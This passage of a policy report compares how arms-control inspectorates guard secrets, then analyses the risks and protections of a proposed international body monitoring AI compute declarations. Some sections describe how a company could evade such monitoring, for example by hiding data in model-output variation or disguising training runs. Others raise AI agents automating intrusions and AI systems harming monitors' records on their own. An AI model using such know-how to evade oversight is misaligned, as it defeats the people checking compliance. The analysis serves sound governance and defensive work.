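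In a 1997 report to the Conference, the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission recommended that the Permanent Court of Arbitration, also in The Hague, handle its paperwork, because using the OPCW's legal office could create an apparent conflict of interest when the organisation was a party to the dispute. OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* set aside money for up to three days of training a year in settling disputes. The procedures allow for mediation, among other methods, and the Conference revised them in November 2022, according to OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission*.

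The commission has prepared extensively but has no known cases. This may be because the classification rules have worked and states have had little to dispute. But a state may also be unable to prove where a leak came from, or may not want to draw attention to the secret it has lost. It would also gain little by winning, because under the annex the organisation is not liable for breaches committed by its staff. The commission's record shows that states were willing to create an independent forum, but not that the forum can resolve a serious accusation.

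### The attempted intrusion of April 2018

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians outside the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch government said they were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had come to break into the organisation's computer network. The boot of their hired car, parked at the hotel next door, held equipment for attacking wireless networks. The Dutch expelled them the same day and published photographs and other evidence that October. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit routine.

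The evidence against the men is strong, because the Dutch seized the equipment in place and displayed it. US prosecutors, who also charged the four, said the GRU sent such teams when remote hacking had failed or had not given enough access. If so, the OPCW's defences against remote attack may have been fairly good. But the OPCW depended on its host country's intelligence service, which had British help, to catch the team.

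At the time, the OPCW was working on two cases in which Russia had a strong interest. It had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, and it was preparing to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. As a member state, Russia could already read the reports the OPCW gave to governments, but an intruder might have found material those reports left out, such as drafts, staff emails or the names of laboratories.

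A day after the arrests, Lavrov publicly quoted what he said were a Swiss laboratory's confidential findings that the Salisbury samples contained traces of another chemical agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that the BZ precursor was in a control sample it had added to test the laboratory's work, and had nothing to do with Salisbury. It is not publicly known how Lavrov obtained the findings. A government can mislead with a genuine detail by leaving out the context, as happened here, and the OPCW had to disclose part of its quality checks to answer him.

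### The Douma leak

No successful hack of the OPCW since then appears to have been publicly confirmed, but the organisation has confirmed a breach by its own inspectors. In May 2019 a group of British academics published an internal engineering assessment of the Douma attack. The assessment cast doubt on whether two gas cylinders found there had fallen from aircraft. This mattered because only the Syrian government and its allies were flying over the town.

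An investigation ordered by the Director-General, Fernando Arias, concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality obligations. Arias said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their supporters saw them as dissenters whom the organisation had ignored.

The investigation examined who had broken the rules, not whether the engineering assessment was right. The Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes between states and the organisation, does not appear to have played any part, since this dispute was between the organisation and its former staff. An inspector who thinks the published conclusion is wrong may see a leak as the only way to reach the public, and neither a classification system nor a commission of this kind offers another.

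### How the bodies compare

| | IAEA | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer of the staff** | The agency | Mostly the governments that lent them | The UN | The OPCW |
| **Source of equipment** | Mainly the agency, with technical help from member states | Largely governments | UN purchasing offices, with help from governments | The OPCW, from a list that member states approve |
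| **Location of the data** | Vienna, with some designs left at plants | New York, with intercepts also in the hands of governments | A central database at headquarters | The Hague, with some papers left at plants |
| **Who examines a complaint** | The Secretariat | The Security Council | The Security Council, with commissioners to advise | The Director-General, with a commission for disputes involving states |

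UNSCOM was the most exposed of the four because its lenders controlled both people and equipment. If the Post was right about the hidden antennas, the technicians who could have discovered them were the ones who had installed them. A body that owns its equipment can have someone other than the installers inspect it. The OPCW also lets the inspected state examine the equipment when a team arrives, so at least one suspicious party can look for a hidden transmitter.

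UNMOVIC's central database probably made it easier to control who saw what, but it also gave intruders a single target. The OPCW, like the IAEA, reduces that risk by leaving some papers at the plants it inspects.

The bodies are most alike in who investigates a complaint, which goes first to the organisation itself or to the Council that oversees it. Amorim's panel had suggested letting UNMOVIC's commissioners consider Iraqi complaints about inspections, but Blix's plan gave the commissioners a general advisory role and did not mention complaints.

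## What a declaration of AI computing power would reveal

No international body yet collects declarations of AI computing power, or compute. If one did, anyone who read a company's list of chips could estimate how large a model the company could train. With the chips' locations and power records, they could also work out where and when the company was training. Some proposals would also give the body access to the models themselves, which a thief could use directly.

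### Proposals for a monitoring body

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Neither report mentions declarations of chips or data centres.

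The prospects for a binding agreement look poor. AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. Guterres is about to leave office, and the UN had not chosen his successor, though one candidate had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts that studies AI but does not inspect anyone. Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN dialogue on governing AI, but GDN Online reported that the dialogue was not intended to produce a treaty.

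*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor whether countries properly regulate their most advanced AI. Only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips, much as states accept nuclear safeguards to buy reactor fuel. This might appeal to countries that lack compute. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

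The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the chips would check that the developer had given notice before granting access.

The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, the long calculations that produce AI models. A technical body would collect the declarations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty and that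 checking compliance could leak sensitive information.

Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. One equivalent is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states submit. She rated its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

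### What a declaration might contain

The proposals would require very different amounts of information. Krawec's inventory would cover all the hardware in a data centre, including its memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also discusses registries of how the chips have been used. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require the most. Before any training run of more than 10²² operations, a state would have to report all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. It would also have to provide copies of the model on request, including the finished version.

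| Item | Who would want it | What disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip numbers and types** | Competitors, investors, rival governments | Show how large a model the owner could train and which suppliers it depends on |
| **Sites** | Saboteurs, military planners | Provide a list of targets |
| **Power supply and use** | Saboteurs, competitors | Show which lines to cut and when large jobs start and stop |
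| **Owners and users** | Competitors, foreign sanctions officials | Expose a company's customers, or a military user behind a commercial name |
| **Records of chip activity** | Competitors, states planning to cheat | Show how a company divides its compute, and what kinds of work the body accepts as normal |
| **Planned training runs** | Competitors, investors, rival governments | Give them months to react before a model appears |
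| **Training code and data** | Competitors, intelligence services | Let them copy methods that cost a great deal to develop |
| **Trained models** | Criminals, intelligence services, competitors | Let them run the model without the developer's safety controls |

The last two rows have no real equivalent at the IAEA. Someone who steals a uranium ledger learns where the uranium is but doesn't obtain any. An AI model is a file, so someone who copies it has the model and needs only enough chips to run it.

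The draft treaty would partly limit this danger by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any model newly trained under it would have used less compute than today's leading ones. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. However, a body that allowed larger runs and checked the results would need access to much more valuable models.

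To protect the data, the draft would also let inspectors review code and data at the training site, with a log of who saw what, but bar them from taking storage devices away. The technical body would, however, share information about declared training runs with the United States and China so that each could check the other. Inspectors representing both countries would have to approve each monitored run on site. A Chinese company's plans would therefore reach the US government under the treaty even without a breach or leak.

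The same governments might act on what they read. If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, the draft would let members escalate to other ways of disrupting it. Scher and colleagues do not specify bombing, but a government that had seen Iran's declared nuclear sites bombed would probably consider the possibility before submitting a list of addresses.

A state that intended to cheat would most want to know what the body had learned from others. If it found out which of its smuggled chips the body had traced, it could declare only those and hide the rest, much as Iran could have used the stolen IAEA papers.

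### What 100,000 chips would reveal

Suppose a company declares that it has 100,000 AI chips of a particular type. A reader can look up the speed of that type, because the manufacturer publishes it. Suppose that speed is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit of measurement.

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so a training run uses only some of their theoretical speed. If the reader assumes 40 per cent, and that the company will use all its chips for 90 days, the calculation is:

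100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 15 times the compute that went into GPT-4 and roughly 300 times the draft treaty's limit. At this rate, the company would pass the limit in about seven hours, so a body enforcing it could not rely on an annual declaration.

The estimate does not depend much on the assumed efficiency. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30 per cent use and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50 per cent. The bigger uncertainty is whether the company will use the chips this way at all, since it may split them between several smaller models or use most of them to answer customers' questions. The chip count therefore gives a good estimate of what a company could do, but a much weaker one of what it is doing.

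If the developer also had to declare the planned number of operations, a reader could work out when the run would end. These chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a planned total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ would take about 90 days. A competitor that saw the declaration before the run began could bring forward its own release.

**Adding the location** would show the reader which country's laws apply and which building to watch. The reader could also match the declaration to public records, such as planning applications and maps of the electricity grid. A saboteur could then find the substation that supplies the data centre and cut its power without entering the building. In 2012, someone attacked the Fordow enrichment plant by cutting its power lines.

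**Adding daily power records** would show when the chips were busy. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site would draw 140 megawatts and use about 3,400 megawatt-hours a day. A jump to that level would suggest that a large job had started, and a sustained fall that it had finished or failed. If the records showed that the chips had been idle for ten of the 90 days, the reader could lower the estimate to 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A saboteur could see when an interruption would do the most damage.

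The power records would also reveal the chip count. Dividing 140 megawatts by 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives 100,000 chips, so a company that declared its power use would hide very little by keeping its inventory secret. The UN's scientific advisers call this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and consider it most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal something more sensitive.

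Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips were doing from measurements such as power use. But they were considering a state that was trying to fool inspectors, perhaps by running pointless calculations to disguise a training run. A company that didn't expect a spy would have no reason to do that, so its records would probably be easier to interpret.

None of these figures would show how good the model was. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Two companies with identical declarations could therefore produce quite different models, and a competitor would need the code or the model to learn why.

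### How compute data differs from nuclear data

#### What outsiders can already see

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need a lot of land, electricity and cooling, and companies often announce them to impress investors. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the world's ten largest data centres, but much harder to track the top 100 or 1,000. Declaring the address of one of the largest would therefore reveal little. The precise number of chips inside, who was using them and what they were training would still be valuable information, because satellites cannot see these details directly.

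The same is true of nuclear sites. The location of Natanz is well known, but even the IAEA could not say exactly where Iran's newer plant at Isfahan was. The AI equivalent of the Isfahan plant would be a modest data centre that a military or intelligence service had built quietly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could reliably find hidden data centres, and would rather track chips from the factory. A declaration would reveal the most about these hidden sites, so governments would be most reluctant to include them.

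#### How quickly the secrets age

Most compute data goes out of date much faster than nuclear data. A good centrifuge drawing can help a weapons programme decades after it was made, and enriched uranium stays usable even longer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the compute used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that continues, today's largest training run will be a quarter of the size of the largest one a year from now, and a sixteenth in two years.

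Information about a training run would lose value over time, but some proposals would have the body learn of the run before it started, when the information was most valuable. The IAEA's accounting reports, by contrast, mostly describe material that has already moved. Some compute data would also stay sensitive for longer, because a data centre stays in the same place for many years and criminals could still misuse a stolen model after better ones had appeared.

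Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A commercial or military advantage might therefore last about that long, and the body might have to protect a declaration of a new training run for the same period. A leak three months after the declaration could still cause most of the harm that an immediate leak would.

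#### How many companies are involved

States own or closely control many of the facilities the IAEA inspects, but private companies own most of the chips used for advanced AI. A government would therefore be promising to hand over companies' secrets. If the body leaked them, a company would lose its customers or its lead, while the government might lose very little. Companies would probably lobby against such a treaty unless it protected them, as chemical manufacturers did when negotiators wrote the OPCW's confidentiality rules.

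The number of companies that would have to declare depends on the threshold. Belfield thinks international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. With so few, removing names from the declarations would do little to hide them, because an informed reader could guess who had 100,000 chips of a certain type. Anonymity works better for the IAEA's environmental samples because the laboratory sees only particles that many plants could have produced.

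Scher and colleagues would set the threshold at the computing power of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group of connected chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent use, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a smaller group could not realistically break the treaty's limit alone. But the threshold would also cover universities, banks, hospitals and small cloud companies, so the body would hold information about far more organisations than the few that train leading models.

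A higher threshold would mean fewer secrets to protect but would be easier to evade. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. Twenty such sites would equal the site in the example above. A body that monitored only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss all of them.

Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated. The UN's scientific advisers estimate that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Its production records would be an excellent check on everyone's declarations, but they would also be a valuable target for theft, since they could show where much of the world's new compute was going.

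### The attackers such a body would face

Scher and Thiergart assume that the most serious attempts to defeat monitoring would come from well-resourced states. Those states would also be the most likely to steal the declarations. Most past intruders at the IAEA were less sophisticated. Parastoo broke in through an old server and took scientists' email addresses, and the North Korean group Kimsuky used fake websites.

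AI has made even simple attacks more dangerous, because attackers now need fewer skilled people to carry them out. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, can search an organisation's websites for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and draft a convincing message to each employee in that person's own language. A group the size of Parastoo could try every server the body had ever connected to the internet, including the ones its staff had forgotten.

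AI also helps attackers after the theft. In the mid-2000s, Iranian officials translated stolen IAEA papers and annotated them by hand. A language model could now translate a whole archive in hours and list every contradiction between documents. It could also match anonymized declarations to job advertisements, electricity contracts and satellite images. Attackers would then have reason to steal information that was once too scattered or tedious to use.

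UN officials cite these dangers in arguing for global rules. In Barbados, Guterres pointed to recent technology outages and cyberattacks as signs of what digital technology can do without adequate controls, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He was warning about weak defences generally, and his remarks do not show that AI caused those incidents. In June 2026, the UN's scientific panel warned specifically that AI might do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious person directing it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. If an AI system can act harmfully on its own, a monitoring body might have to defend its records against the systems it monitors as well as against people.

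AI companies may not be much safer places to keep the data. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, the highest of which are meant to stop leading states. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met the third level, at which it could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Companies have had two years to improve since. But if a spy can still steal a chip inventory from the company that owns the chips, giving a copy to an international body adds less risk than it first appears to.

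The added risk comes mainly from keeping all the declarations in one place. Without declarations, a foreign intelligence service that wanted to know how much computing power eight companies in three countries had would need to break into eight networks, some of which national intelligence agencies might be helping to defend. If all eight companies had filed declarations, it would need to break into only the network where those were stored.

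Defenders can use AI too. Brundage suggests that trustworthy "AI auditors" could help an inspection body track details that humans would miss, and similar systems could look for weaknesses in the body's own network before an attacker found them. But a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make the best models, so the body would probably have to get its defensive AI from the companies and governments it was monitoring. UNSCOM similarly relied on outside governments for its listening equipment in Iraq.

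## How an AI monitoring body could protect or avoid holding secrets

An AI monitoring body could guard compute declarations closely, or it could arrange its checks so that it held very little. Researchers have designed checks that would leave it with only short codes or a yes-or-no answer. The simplest methods are ready now but would give a thief a lot to steal, while the most protective ones were still mostly designs in mid-2026.

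### A central registry

Each owner would report its chips, their types and their addresses to a central registry. The body's staff would compare these reports with chipmakers' sales records to look for undeclared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that seven of eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements include a registry of chip locations.

The body could limit access by splitting each declaration between two databases. One would list chip counts under code numbers, and the other, run by different staff, would link the code numbers to names and addresses. An analyst could then add up a country's chips without learning where they were. An intruder would need both databases to match chip counts to owners, except for the largest owners, who could be identified from their chip counts alone.

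A registry of AI chips needs no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. At 1,000 characters per chip, the registry would take up about 20 gigabytes. It would be cheap to run, but a thief could take all of it on an ordinary USB stick.

Some of the registry's contents would not be secret. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. However, it has matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large facilities. A stolen registry would therefore reveal much more new information about the chips' locations than about their owners.

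Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, which could include the models themselves. They acknowledge that an enemy could use data centre addresses as a target list, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is only partly reassuring, because each superpower could have retaliated against an attack, while many countries with data centres could not.

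### Records that stay at the data centre

The monitoring body could keep the more sensitive records out of its headquarters. It would install meters at a data centre and store the readings on site. Inspectors would visit, read the logs with the owner's staff present, compare them with the declaration and take away only their conclusions. A hacker who broke into the headquarters would find those conclusions but not the daily power figures.

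Baker and colleagues suggest this arrangement for power readings, following IAEA practice. They would also let the owner examine a random sample of the measuring devices for hidden functions.

The cost depends on how much detail the body needs. A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre's power use, but measuring each chip's precisely could mean redesigning the servers and fitting thousands of sensors. The meters exist, but researchers still need a reliable way to infer from the readings how much computing a site has done.

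The owner could also withhold or lose the records, as happened with the camera footage from Karaj. Some records would be sensitive in themselves. A company might have to keep customers' questions that it would otherwise have deleted, including medical details or classified information, so that inspectors could check how it had used its chips. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this data would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it.

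### Managed access to a data centre

Suppose the company in the earlier example has declared 100,000 chips in one building. Under managed access, the company and the monitoring body would first agree on which claim to check, here the number and type of chips. The company's staff would switch off screens, cover unrelated equipment and escort the inspectors through the halls. The inspectors would count the racks, choose some at random and compare the serial numbers with the declaration. Both sides would read the inspection notes before the inspectors left.

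This could start at once, and would mainly take staff time and interrupt some work. It is better suited to counting chips than to checking what they are doing, because a hall full of chips looks much the same whether the job they are running is permitted or forbidden, and the company may have switched off the screen that would show the difference.

Employees can fill part of this gap. Baker and colleagues propose that a company regularly send relevant staff to an office that the body guards, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. An employee would read the company's declaration on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives, and report whether it matched what they knew. The body would receive only a short code confirming that the employee had seen the same declaration the company had made elsewhere. The body could then learn that a declaration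 was false without reading it.

Interviews like this need relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined government, which could give the secret work to loyal employees and keep everyone else away from it.

### Committing to a chip count

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix its declaration now and reveal it later. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The same data always produces the same code, and even a small change to the data produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a code.

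The company could hash the number 100,000 and send the body the result, but this would not keep the number secret. Suppose an attacker steals the hash and knows that the number is between one and ten million. Without reversing the hash, the attacker can find the number by hashing 1, then 2, and so on until a result matches the stolen one. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second would need at most ten seconds.

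To prevent this, the company adds a long secret random number before hashing:

commitment = hash(secret random number, 100,000)

A 256-bit random number has 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible values. The attacker has to guess both this number and the chip count, so there are about 1.2 × 10⁸⁴ combinations. At 10²⁰ guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10⁶⁴ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

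The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The company picks a random number, computes the commitment and sends it to the body. It keeps the random number and the chip count to itself.
2. The body stores the commitment with the date.
3. When an inspector visits, the company reveals the chip count and the random number.
4. The inspector hashes them together and checks that the result matches the stored commitment. If the company now gives a count of 90,000, the codes will differ, and it has no practical way to find another random number that would make them match.
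5. The inspector checks the count against the chips in the building.

The fifth step is essential because a match shows only that the company has not changed its figure, which could have been false from the start.

The company also needs a new random number for each declaration. If it reused a number and its chip count had not changed, it would produce the same code twice, and anyone who saw both codes would know that it had added no chips.

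The same method works for individual chips. The company could commit to each serial number separately, then hash those codes into one so that the number of codes did not reveal how many chips it had. An inspector would choose 300 entries at random, and the company would reveal only those. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, the inspector would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

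Hash functions are already widely used and need almost no computing power. But the body cannot act on a figure while it holds only the hash. For instance, it could not add up a country's chips until the owners revealed their counts. A company could submit a hash of its training plan and reveal the plan six months later, when competitors would gain little from it, but the company might have broken the rules long before then.

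#### Committing to everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to all data entering or leaving a data centre. A device on the cables would hash the traffic in batches and send only the hashes to the monitoring body. A glass splitter would give the company a copy of what the device sent, so the company could recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else.

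The body would later pick some hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the original data for a private check. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there was.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for components. They had simulated parts of the design in software but had not tested the full device in hardware.

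They also found a large gap. AI models do not always give exactly the same answer to the same question, so a cheating company could hide data in the small variations. In the worst case, it could smuggle 40 megabits a second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This would mainly help the company deceive the monitoring body, but it also matters for secrecy, because a body that could not rule out cheating would probably ask to see more.

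### Checks that release only a verdict

Checking whether a model or training run follows the rules requires examining it. The monitoring body could leave this to a computer that reads the secret data and releases only "pass" or "fail".

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have a protected area for this kind of work. The company and the body would agree on a test program. The company would supply its model in encrypted form, and the chip would decrypt it only inside the protected area. The chip would then run the test there and release the result, with a digital signature showing which program had produced the result.

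Both sides would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites two further weaknesses identified by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. An attacker may be able to infer secrets from the chip's power use or timing. And if someone breaks the cryptography built into the chip, the owner has to replace the hardware.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", where rival states would inspect the equipment and code together. They think this centre, along with new monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, could make it possible to check compliance with rules on AI development within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

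Naci Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) argues against trying to build complex chips that rival states would both trust. Arms control researchers tried to do this for nuclear inspections for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics. Cankaya would instead put three small groups of computers inside the company's data centre, connected to the outside only by a few monitored links. The company would trust one group, the monitoring body another, and a third party the last.

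The company would give all three groups the records the body had chosen to check. Each group would repeat the original calculation and test the result against the rules. A verdict would leave the room only if all three agreed, and both sides would see exactly what left. Because each side would have its own computers checking the others, neither would have to trust the other's equipment.

The target in Cankaya's draft is a total cost below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, the company's 100,000 chips would cost $3.1 billion, so the two limits would be $310 million and $31 million. These are goals rather than estimates, because nobody has built the full system.

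A commenter on the draft objected that repeating calculations exactly would require companies to stop changing much of their software, which would slow all their work. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives repeatable results, and the commenter conceded the point. Training a new model is harder to repeat, and the draft leaves more of that problem unsolved.

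#### Proofs without a trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually remove the need for a trusted computer. It proves mathematically that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, and reveals nothing else about the data. The company would produce the proof, and the monitoring body would only have to check it.

These proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya's draft cites an experiment in which one AI chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a fairly small language model, or about 108 proofs a day. But the body would need proofs for only a sample of requests. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of them failed, the body could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests had broken the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the company would need about ten times as many chips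 to produce the same number of proofs.

### What remains exposed

#### The verdict

Yes-or-no answers that each reveal very little can together reveal a lot. Suppose the monitoring body knows that a company has fewer than ten million chips, and may ask whether the count is above any number it chooses. It could start with five million and halve the remaining range with each answer. It would know the exact count after 24 questions, because 2²⁴ is more than ten million. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the body could ask them.

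Failures can leak information too. A computer rigged to give a different result from the others could leak one bit that way, so Cankaya's draft calls for an investigation after a set number of faults. Baker and colleagues warn that a test could leak algorithms if it released even a few kilobytes instead of a verdict.

#### What inspectors know

An inspector who has walked through a data centre will remember its layout, its cooling system and roughly how much of it was in use. Encryption cannot protect this knowledge. The body can send inspectors in mixed teams who watch one another, but it cannot stop them from talking afterwards.

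#### Flaws in the trusted computer

Researchers have shown that a chip factory could plant a hidden weakness by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change adds no parts and leaves the layout the same, so it is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Using three groups of computers helps only if they don't share a weakness, so their parts and software have to come from different sources.

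A flaw here would also be much worse than a leak from the registry, because the computers would handle models and customer data in readable form. The body would have helped to gather the most valuable secrets in a single room, even though it would keep few in its own offices.

#### Future weaknesses in cryptography

Most of these protections depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI is getting better at finding shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature method, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use.

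The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the methods affected. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Post-quantum methods are newer and designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

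VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. US intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The main danger for a monitoring body is that someone copies its encrypted files now and reads them once the encryption can be broken. A training plan would probably be worthless by then, but the address of a secret data centre might still be useful. The body could reduce this risk by using post-quantum encryption from the start.

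The commitments would probably survive these particular findings. The weaknesses are unlikely to affect hash functions, since one of NIST's post-quantum standards relies on them. A future flaw in a hash function might also do more to help a company lie about its chip count than to help an attacker learn it. With a long enough random number, almost every chip count would fit the stored code, so an attacker who could work backwards from the code would still not know which count was right. But the company could use the same flaw to switch to a different count. The body would have to ask companies for new commitments before an old hash function failed.

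The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack that fully breaks a system is easy to check, because anyone can run the code. Smaller shortcuts often need expert review, so the body would need its own cryptographers to judge when to change methods.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), also argues that AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, because the world is already choosing replacements for its older methods and can test them before adopting them. A new body would benefit because it would have no old systems to convert. However, HAWK was itself designed to withstand quantum computers, so newer methods are not necessarily safer.

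The December findings also raise a political problem. The two companies told the US government about the weaknesses and restricted everyone else's access to the details. That was reasonable, but companies the monitoring body oversees, and one of its most powerful members, could then know about a flaw in the body's defences before it did. Other governments would probably want a guarantee that the body would hear of such flaws immediately.

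### Rules for the organisation

Even with technical protections, the body would still have to guard inspection results, correspondence and suspicions. It could start by sending its reports to fewer people. If each reader posed a one-in-a-thousand risk of a leak, as assumed earlier for IAEA reports, cutting the readership from 1,000 to 50 would lower the chance of a leak from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. Unless the body suspected a violation, it could send most governments only its verdict and give the details to a small committee. The excluded governments would have to trust the committee, and might refuse if their rivals were on it.

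**Short retention** would limit what an intruder could find. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep sensitive usage data for only days when checks find no discrepancies. But inspectors sometimes need old records, and Cankaya's draft would let them re-examine past activity with better software. The body could delete its own copies early while companies kept the originals for longer, with commitments to show whether anyone had altered them. This would leave less to steal from the body, but the companies' records would be at risk for longer.

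**Staff rules** would have to protect secrets from AI companies as well as from foreign intelligence services. The body should employ its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did. It could require them to sign a confidentiality undertaking that lasts beyond their employment. It could also bar them from working for an AI developer for a year or two after they leave, because their knowledge of several companies would be valuable to a competitor. With such a ban, the body would have to pay generously to hire people with the right skills.

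**Complaints** would need to go to a panel outside the body's management, like the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission but with stronger powers. The panel should be able to read access logs, hire its own forensic experts and award compensation, so that companies have a reason to use it.

The monitoring body should be required to give **notice of breaches**. European Union data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious breach to a regulator, and a treaty could set a similar deadline for telling the owners of the affected data. The first notice could be private, to avoid alerting the intruder. It should separate what investigators have confirmed from what they have found no sign of. Outside experts should check the final account.

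### The case that it could keep its secrets

Supporters can argue that the body would not need to hold the most valuable secrets. A company could keep its models in its own building, while the body held codes that would be useless to a thief. The company could monitor everything that left the building, so it would not have to rely on the body's promises.

Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on data centre computing after about five years of serious work, but not immediately. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic: that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that a treaty might cover even secret military and intelligence uses.

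The first reply is that the research still has to be done. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a determined cheat could probably get around the technical methods until research made substantial progress. A year later, Cankaya and colleagues had still not tested their device in hardware. If governments wanted a treaty quickly, they would have to start with a registry and human inspectors, which protect secrets less well.

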